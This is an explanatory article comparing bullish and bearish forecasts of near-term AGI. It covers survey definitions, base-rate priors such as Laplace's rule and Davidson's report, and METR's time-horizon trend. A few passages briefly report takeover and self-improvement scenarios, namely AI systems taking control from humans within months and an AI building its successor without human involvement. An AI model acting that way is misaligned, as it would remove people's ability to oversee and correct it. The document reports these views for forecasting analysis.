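# Bull and bear forecasts of near-term AI progress: how each side weighs the evidence

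## The two sides and the events they forecast

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into two camps. "Bulls" think it likely that within about five years AI will be able to do most of the mental work that human experts now do. "Bears" think this unlikely, because they believe either that current methods lack something or that the gains will slow. Both camps usually forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most human mental work at least as well as people. This definition is loose, and each forecaster makes it precise in a different way, so well-known forecasts can be fifty years apart even though their one-line descriptions sound nearly the same.

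The forecasts also change quickly, so a forecast is nearly useless without the date it was issued. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and within days several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier.

### How companies build the models

The two sides disagree mostly about large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Each model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these parameters by training the model rather than writing its abilities in by hand.

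Training starts with pretraining. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network outputs a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly to raise the probability of the word that did come next. The adjustments are meant to minimize the average of −log p over trillions of words, where p is the probability the network gave to the true next word. Nobody teaches the network grammar or chemistry directly, but parameters that capture them predict text better, so the procedure favours those parameters.

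A pretrained model can continue a text, but that doesn't mean it can do a job well, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This works best where scoring is easy and reliable. A computer can check in seconds whether software passes its tests or a mathematics answer is right. Scoring a business plan or a research direction is much harder, and much of the bear case depends on that difference.

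Other gains come without changing the model's parameters. With extra computation at the time of answering ("test-time compute"), the model writes out pages of intermediate reasoning, or makes several attempts, before giving a final answer. Agent scaffolding is ordinary software that passes the model's output to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and returns the results, so the model can act, use the result and try again. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) names pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and scaffolding as the four drivers of progress. In March 2025 he predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and by October 2026 he judged that they had so far.

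All four use computing power, and developers can push each further by spending more. Forecasters call this scaling, which means improving AI by applying more computing power, data and money to known methods. A new idea is a change of method that more computing power alone would not supply. The distinction is blurry, because long written reasoning and scaffolding were new ideas a few years ago. Much of the disagreement between bulls and bears is about how far scaling can improve AI before new ideas are needed.

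### What "bull" and "bear" mean

The terms "bull" and "bear" come from the stock market, where bulls bet on rising prices and bears on falling ones. Daniel Reeves defined them for AI in *Bulls vs Bears*, a February 2025 post in the newsletter AGI Friday. His bulls believe that scaling up existing neural networks will lead to AGI. He also counts as mostly bullish anyone who thinks that scaling needs a handful of further breakthroughs and that the time is ripe for them. His bears believe that progress will stall before it reaches human level, and that AGI is therefore decades away. His prime example of a bear is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who regards generative AI as a dead end.

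A month later, in March 2025, Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case* on the forum LessWrong. He expected that none of the known routes would be enough for AGI. He thought more pretraining would bring subtle improvements, and gains from reinforcement learning would not carry over to work that is hard to check. He expected language models to end up as very useful tools. But he thought few insights were missing, and he put AGI roughly 5 to 15 years away.

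That fits Reeves's definition awkwardly. A guess of 2030 to 2040 is not "decades away", yet Ruthenis rejects the bulls' account of how AGI will come about more firmly than most people do. The labels combine a view about when AGI will arrive with a view about how, and many people hold only one of the two. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, covers a poll of 103 AI researchers that the outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. In the poll, 22.3% thought that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five, for a total of 66%. In the same poll, 52.4% held that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. The two shares add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% of the sample must hold both opinions. Some of them may be among those who think AGI already exists, which would make their answers hard to interpret. The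 sample is small, but the arithmetic does not depend on its being representative.

The date is the more useful dividing line, because a dated forecast can turn out right or wrong. By this definition, bulls argue that AI able to do most expert mental work is likely within about five years, by whatever route, and bears argue that it is not.

You can't infer from either label whether a person expects AI to be good or bad for the world. Reeves calls the bull–bear spectrum independent of beliefs about how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get AI systems to pursue what people want them to. Some bulls expect catastrophe and others expect utopia. On the bear side, Ruthenis wrote that once somebody finds the missing approach, everyone will by default die within a year. Marcus has supported a pause in training the most advanced models because of the harm that unreliable AI does in the short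 term, even without AGI.

The two questions are logically independent, but people's motives can still link their answers. Ruthenis suspected that people who dread AGI guard so hard against wishful thinking that they accept exaggerated claims about what AI can do. A commenter under his post saw the opposite bias in the wider public, many of whom would like AI not to amount to much. Both could be right, since they were describing different people.

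### Different events under one name

Before comparing two forecast dates, it helps to check that they refer to the same event, because the events people mean by "timelines" could be years apart. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists some of them: an AI system with a particular capability, a visible effect on the physical world, the point at which humans no longer contribute to AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction.

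*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the fullest definition of AGI in current use. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and at no more than five times the cost of the human. This is a demanding definition because a system that falls short in even one occupation doesn't qualify. The panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than forecasting AGI directly.

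The median expert gave that an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People who quote "2050" tend to drop that assumption, which changes the number. The overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it multiplies medians of separate answers, but it shows the size of the effect.

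**Tasks and occupations.** AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them about two events. The first is high-level machine intelligence, when unaided AI can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is full automation of labor, when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, researchers gave an even chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098.

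The 56-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to explain. An occupation is, on any natural reading, a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The chance of automating all occupations by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of automating all tasks by then. Yet respondents gave a later date for occupations. AI Impacts asked only some of the participants about machine intelligence, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers, but the group as a whole has no coherent date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. AI Impacts's definition does not support this, because it concerns what machines "could be built" to do, not what firms have adopted, though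 respondents may well have pictured adoption anyway. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

The earlier round had the same oddity, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both sets of answers into a single estimate, and finds that others have reported the task figures far more widely than the occupation figures. A bull can accurately quote 2042 and a bear 2098 from the same survey. AI Impacts also varies the form of the question, asking some people for the year by which an event reaches a given probability and others for the probability by a given year.

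AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. It wrote to almost 20,000 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues where the survey found its names.

**Metaculus** is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a fixed list of tests, including a conversation test, school-level mathematics and an old video game. A separate question on "general" AI sets harder tests and adds robotics. A July 2026 copy of Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave forecasts of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the harder definition is too strict because robotics lags behind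 and a system could do remote office work without it. It also calls the definition too loose because it doesn't test long projects or new scientific insight, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The site's forecasters also seem to be unusually keen on AI. When 33 superforecasters considered the same harder definition in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, their median forecast was a 25% chance by 2048.

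**The AI Futures Project.** This research group, best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, defines two of its milestones by what a company would choose. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, though it might still find people useful. A third milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

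Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026 that SAR will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Individual members of the group put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines, and the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's estimate for Anthropic was the largest single reason for the change.

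Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026). This event resembles SAR, but either could come first. An AI might build a successor alone before it can do the job as well as the best human team, or a company might have a SAR but keep people involved for safety. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", which matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains what that forecast would require and argues against it.

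Side by side, with the nearest dates first:

| Event | Forecast by, and when | Date or probability | Conditions and requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI" | Anthropic, March 2025 (Redwood Research) | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Nobel-level ability across most disciplines |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
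| Superhuman AI Researcher | thezvi, November 2026 | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under | A deliberate slowdown would make it later |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks |
| AI successor built without people | Jack Clark, May 2026 (The Decoder) | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by end of 2028 | No human involvement in building it |
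| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | A fixed list of tests, no robotics |
| General AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | Harder tests, robotics included |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | 50% by 2042 | AI works unaided |
| AGI, by agreement of the panel | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Median 2047 | Only if it happens before 2100 (80%) |
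| AGI, by agreement of the panel | Experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Median 2050 | Only if it happens before 2100 (80%) |
| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | 50% by 2098 | Machines "could be built", whether or not firms use them |

Differences in definition explain only some of these gaps. TED-AI must beat top experts, while the panel's AGI need only beat the 90th-percentile professional, yet the AI Futures Project forecasts TED-AI more than twenty years sooner. The panel's other requirements might account for part of this gap. If a company kept a TED-AI to itself, or ran it at a hundred times the cost of a human, the panel's AGI would not yet exist, which could plausibly add a few years. Some of the gap may also arise because the panel answered six months before METR published its estimate. The rest reflects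 disagreement about the world.

### How one person can hold an early date and a late one

Take an imaginary forecaster who gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2028. She thinks that if SAR arrives by then, AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense has a 30% chance of following by 2035, and that otherwise its chance is 5%. She has ordinary reasons for this. AI research takes place on computers and many of its results come back quickly. A system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every desk job would have to learn from records that hospitals and law firms do not share, and from decisions whose results take years to appear. Her overall probability for AGI by 2035 is then

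0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

So she is a bull about automated AI research and a bear about AGI, without any contradiction.

A colleague agrees with her about SAR and the 5%. But he expects a SAR to soon design much better AI, which then learns the remaining professions quickly, so he replaces her 30% with 90%. His probability of AGI by 2035 is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Debating when SAR will arrive wouldn't narrow their disagreement, since they already agree on that. Their crux, meaning the question whose answer would bring their forecasts closer together, is what happens in the years after AI research becomes automatic.

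The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel fits this pattern, expecting AI to handle a full day of a programmer's work about twenty years before AGI. In the same survey that produced the 2050 median for AGI, experts forecast when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled human eight hours or more. Their median was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028.

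### When the wording changes the answer

Even a carefully designed survey's results can be misreported. In the first round of its expert panel survey, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. It then reported those percentages as the probability of each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 25% of the panel to call it rapid. She would answer 25%, and the institute would report this as a 25% chance of rapid progress, even though she thinks there is no chance of it.

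The same critic complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed very fast progress, so a committed bear had no scenario to choose. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point about percentages and revised both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel. The 2026 question on AGI still depends on what a majority of panelists will say, but the institute asks directly for the probability of that majority, so the mistake does not recur.

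### Who stands where in late 2026

Individual forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks a group of named people and shows that during 2025 only Benjamin Todd moved his date closer. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the group who changed their date moved it closer. Forecasters moved their dates closer again in November. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027.

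The AI Futures Project and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano are now both near the bullish end. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Christiano thinks AI systems could take control from humans within 6 to 12 months, and he has called for a pause. Mowshowitz takes a 2027 SAR seriously but worries that others have overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility. He also notes, with some impatience, that METR's estimate mostly matched what the companies had been saying for months. He made only minor changes to his own view in his post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

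Researchers outside the companies tend to be more doubtful. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that explosive growth would follow. Forecasters are similarly divided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that AI progress would soon compress the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. The interviews and the pilot study predate METR's estimate.

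Some skeptics do not fit either label well. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the strongest bull position into the claims that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that such systems will transform the world very soon after. The people he calls responsible skeptics, among them the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI policy researcher Séb Krier and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, accept that AI is improving fast and do not claim that machines are incapable in principle of what humans do. They doubt that the changes ahead will be as fast or as large as the bulls expect. Williams leans toward their view, but he thinks that none of their arguments is decisive and that even the best of them do not refute the bulls' view of where AI is heading. A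 skeptic of this sort could accept an early date for AI that does most expert work, which would make him a bull by the five-year test, and still expect the economy to take decades to change.

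## Starting probabilities and the burden of proof

Two people can read the same test result and still disagree widely because they started with very different probabilities. A starting probability, which statisticians call a prior, is the chance someone gives an event before considering the specific evidence for it. Bears usually start with a low probability for any fast and sweeping change, so they need a lot of evidence to raise it. Bulls start higher, or they think the usual reasons for starting low don't apply to AI.

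### Why bears start low

Bears argue that very large, fast changes rarely happen, so a prediction of one needs unusually strong evidence. Williams calls this argument "default scepticism". The bulls he has in mind predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. A bear therefore begins by doubting them, before looking at any measurement of what AI can do.

To turn "rarely" into a number, she needs a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their frequency to be a guide. Davidson (2021) tried several in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. For one, he assumed that two developments in history had changed work and society as much as AGI might. He gave more weight to years of rapid technological progress, and concluded that the yearly chance of AGI should start below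 1 in 130, or less than 4% over five years. He warned that history offers very few comparable developments, and possibly none.

The argument is weaker against the five-year bull case alone. AI could do most expert work long before the economy changed much, in which case past economic revolutions would be the wrong reference class.

Bulls also reply that past years are a poor guide because so few resources went into AI then. Developers have increased the computing power used for their largest models several-fold each year, and bulls say no earlier technology had inputs that grew this fast. If computing power drives progress, the next five years could bring much more of it than five average years since the field began.

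### The rule of succession

Both arguments fit into one formula, the rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. For AGI, each past year of research counts as a trial that could have produced it but didn't. The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that because p is unknown, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first trial.

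For a given p, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

So at the outset the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m failures is 1/(n + m + 1). Once n trials have failed, the chance that the next m will fail too is the ratio of these, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

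1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1).

Researchers usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. That makes 70 years without success by 2026, and the formula gives a 5/76 chance, or about 6.6%, of success in the next five.

A bull would rather count doublings of the computing power used to train the largest model. Davidson starts such a count from what one dollar would have bought in 1956, or about 6.5 × 10⁵ arithmetic operations by his price figures. If the largest training run today takes about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, there have been about 69 doublings without AGI. If the amount keeps growing fivefold a year, the next five years will bring 11.6 more, and the chance of AGI over that period is 11.6/81.6, or about 14%.

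The two counts of past failures are almost equal because computing power doubled about once a year on average. The bull's figure is twice the bear's only because the doublings now come more than twice as fast. The higher figure depends on that growth continuing and on AGI getting closer with each doubling rather than with each year.

Neither figure deserves much trust, because the formula assumes an even chance of success on the first trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of Davidson's report, points out that on this assumption the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 should have given themselves a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson finds that the ten-year chance rises to 99% if each month, rather than each year, counts as a trial. That change barely affects the forecast from 2026 (60/901, or 6.7%), because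 the long run of failures now outweighs the starting assumption.

Davidson fixes this by choosing the first-trial chance separately. If that chance is 1/N and the rest of the method is unchanged, the formula becomes m/(N + n + m − 1). Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's version.

| Chance of success on the first trial | Counting years (70 past, 5 ahead) | Counting doublings (69 past, 11.6 ahead) |
|---|---|---|
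| 1/2 | 6.6% | 14.2% |
| 1/50 | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| 1/100 | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| 1/300 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.5% | 1.1% |

These numbers weaken a common bear argument, that seventy years of failure show AGI to be far off. Someone who started at 1/300 a year has dropped only to 1/370 after 70 failures. Her forecast is low almost entirely because she expected, before anyone had tried, that AGI would take centuries. The failures matter far more to someone who started at 1/2, because they have lowered his estimate to 1/72.

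### Davidson's estimate and the objections to it

Davidson imagines a person who goes into isolation in 1956 and learns each year only how much labour and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He calls the person's resulting forecast a semi-informative prior. It draws on general knowledge of how long ambitious research takes, but not on knowledge of how AI works or how good it has become.

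To estimate the first-trial chance, he relied most on ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because a list of successes makes research look easier than it is, he lowered the chance to 1/300 a year, which implies a 25% chance within a century. He also looked at famous conjectures, which mathematicians had resolved at about 1 in 170 a year, but he thought them the least like AGI.

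Treating each year as a trial, he arrived at a central estimate of a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Accounting for growth in the number of researchers raised this to 8%, and accounting for growth in computing power instead raised it to 15%. His overall figure, which reserves some probability for AGI being impossible, was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. He says he set the weights on the different methods by intuition. When he also assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his overall figure fell from 8% to 4.6%.

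Computing power has grown faster than his cautious scenario allowed. In that scenario, the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million, which would buy about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations at his forecast prices. If today's largest run takes 5 × 10²⁶, the industry has nearly reached that level ten years early. Bulls can count this only partly in their favour, because none of the extra doublings produced AGI, so they also count as failed trials.

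The method's most serious weakness, which Davidson lists, is that it ignores how close current systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, but by late 2026 it could just as well make them too low. The method is also insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI. AI that can do most expert mental work is an easier target than software that does virtually everything a human can, yet the method counts the same number of failed years for both.

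Laplace's rule also assumes that the chance of success is the same on every trial. But AGI probably takes many steps, so it could hardly have arrived in 1957. Davidson tried models in which AGI needs several separate achievements, and his figures for 2036 changed by less than a factor of two. Those models assume that nobody knows how many achievements are still missing, however, and a bear who claims to know gets a very different answer. Laplace's rule, applied in 2020, gives a 20% chance of any one achievement by 2036. If two independent achievements are missing, the chance of getting both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and with three missing it is 0.8%. This is probably the best argument for a very low probability, but it fails if a single advance could supply all the missing achievements.

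Others reject the approach altogether. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that research has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the prior useless. Davidson's reply to such objections is that the trials aren't needed, because one can read the same curve directly as a spread of opinion about how much time or computing power AGI will need. This answers the mathematical objection, but someone still has to choose the curve.

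### Flight, alchemy and the Riemann hypothesis

A forecast based on past failures can depend heavily on when the count begins, as the history of flight shows. George Cayley set out the design of a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, and the Wright brothers flew one with an engine in 1903. A forecaster at the end of 1898 who counted 99 years of failure would have put the chance of success within five years at 5/105, or 4.8%. If she had started from Otto Lilienthal's first glider flights in 1891, she would have counted seven years of failure and put the chance at 5/13, or 38%.

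AI has the same problem. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. If the first trial is given a 50% chance of success, starting then raises the five-year probability from 6.6% to 5/32, or 16%. A bull who thinks serious attempts began only recently can reasonably use the later date, but she can't justify that choice from the formula alone.

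Suppose alchemists had spent 1,500 years trying and failing to make gold from other metals by chemical means. Laplace's rule would give them a 6% chance of success in the following century. The true chance was zero, because chemical reactions don't turn one element into another, but nobody could have learned that by counting failures. Davidson answers that alchemy calls for different inputs, such as an earlier start and a higher probability that the goal is impossible. He thinks AGI deserves only a small probability of being impossible, since most experts consider it feasible and humans already have general intelligence. That seems right, but the higher probability for alchemy is easier to justify with hindsight, since a medieval alchemist could also have cited learned men who thought the goal feasible.

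A more recent success came in mathematics, with the hypothesis about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859. Williams reported in November 2026 that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had found a proof, and that others had since verified it. At the end of 2021, Laplace's rule would have given a proof within five years a 3% chance, and the historical rate for conjectures gives almost the same number. Events with a 3% chance sometimes happen, so this doesn't refute either method. But a count of years leaves out the new tool mathematicians had, and bulls complain about this kind of omission. A bear can answer that the example comes to mind only because somebody proved the hypothesis, while many other old conjectures remain open.

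A fair test needs cases chosen without regard to how they turned out. Davidson suggested listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter, then checking how well the method would have predicted them. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposed applying the same prior to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If the prior makes several of these look imminent and none arrives, its probabilities are too high.

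### Carlini's case for wide margins

Carlini (2025) argued in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that nobody should be confident either way. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had dismissed language models as toys until a few years earlier, wrote the essay in March 2025 and disclosed that he would join Anthropic the following week. He would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they only became cheaper and somewhat better. He thought something in between was more likely than either.

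His reason is that nobody knows where the limit lies. Physical laws prevent anyone from reaching the moon by building taller towers, but no known law caps what a language model can do. Critics have proposed limits, such as an inability to solve problems that need many steps of reasoning, but models have since passed at least some of them. Carlini still expected some fundamental obstacle to stop exponential improvement, but admitted he had "no earthly idea" what it would be. He asks people who believe in such a limit to commit in advance to a specific one and change their minds if a model passes it.

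This leaves him unsure who has the burden of proof. Someone who claims that a machine can do everything a human can, only better, would ordinarily have to show it. But if a trend has held while the inputs grew a millionfold, perhaps anyone who says the trend will stop should explain why. The disagreement is again about reference classes. AGI within five years looks improbable if it is classed with sweeping transformations, and more probable if it is classed as the continuation of a long-running trend.

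Long-running trends do stop, however, and Carlini's own example is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. A sensible observer might then have expected a base on the moon, but within another five years the share had halved, and it never recovered. Growth in inputs supports the bull case only as long as the funding continues.

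Carlini makes a good case against certainty, but his argument doesn't give a probability. Both of his futures can be possible whether the chance of AGI within five years is 5% or 60%. Treating all future dates as equally likely doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on the range of dates chosen. A ten-year range gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first five years, while a hundred-year range gives only 5%. Ignorance about when AGI will arrive is no reason to choose one range over the other, so it doesn't justify a bull in calling the odds even or a bear in calling them negligible.

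Forecasters who agree on a starting probability can still disagree about how firmly to hold it. A forecaster should give heads a 50% chance both for a coin she knows is fair and for one whose bias she knows nothing about, but ten heads in a row should change her estimate much only in the second case. Davidson's method includes a setting for this firmness. With his usual choice, 100 years without AGI reduce a yearly chance of 1/100 to 1/200, while a forecaster ten times as sure of her starting figure would lower it only to 1/110. Very few past technologies closely resemble AGI, which is a reason to let evidence about actual AI systems change any of these starting figures substantially.

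## Extending measured trends into the future

When bulls turn to evidence about actual AI systems, they usually start with charts on which scores have climbed for years. Their main argument has four premises:

1. AI capability has risen steadily on some measure.
2. Whatever caused the rise will continue for the next few years.
3. The measure tracks the ability that matters, which here is doing expert mental work.
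4. On that measure, the level needed for expert work is only a few doublings away.

*My AI Opinions*, a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a cautious version of this argument. It accepts METR's trend but puts its median date for AGI, defined as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, years later than the trend implies. The post gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, and estimates that the trend reaches human level near the early end of that range. The later dates allow for the possibility that progress stalls or that computing power runs short around 2028.

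The third premise depends on how closely the tests resemble real work, and results look much weaker on real work. The other three premises depend mostly on figures that METR and Epoch AI publish.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A single test is a poor way to track AI progress over the long term. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon score near the maximum, and that scores on the harder replacement test aren't comparable with the old ones. METR avoids this problem by rating each task according to how long a skilled person takes to do it.

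*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) places 170 tasks on this scale. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data files should be converted, then write a program that converts them. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty. A computer scores every task.

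METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks without any prior knowledge of the project. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times that successful people took. For some tasks METR had no reliable human times and relied on estimates. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve is equivalent to

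p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five implies a β of about 0.86, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would still complete about 12% of 160-hour tasks.

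The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do. It has little to do with how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR first estimated at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people evidently misses much of what makes it hard for a model. This supports Gary Marcus's objection, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, to using human time as the measure of difficulty.

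### The series and its doubling times

The first figure below comes from Kwa and colleagues. The next five come from the larger set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, and the last is METR's estimate as reported by Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
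| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where every doubling takes up the same height. Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019.

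But the estimated doubling time depends on the year the trend is measured from, much as a forecast from past failures depends on when the count begins. In January METR put the doubling time at 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. METR gave a range of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure but published no margin of error for the 89-day figure, which uses the fewest models.

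The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new set is better but says its tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake, so none of the January figures is exact.

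METR updated its measurements again on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

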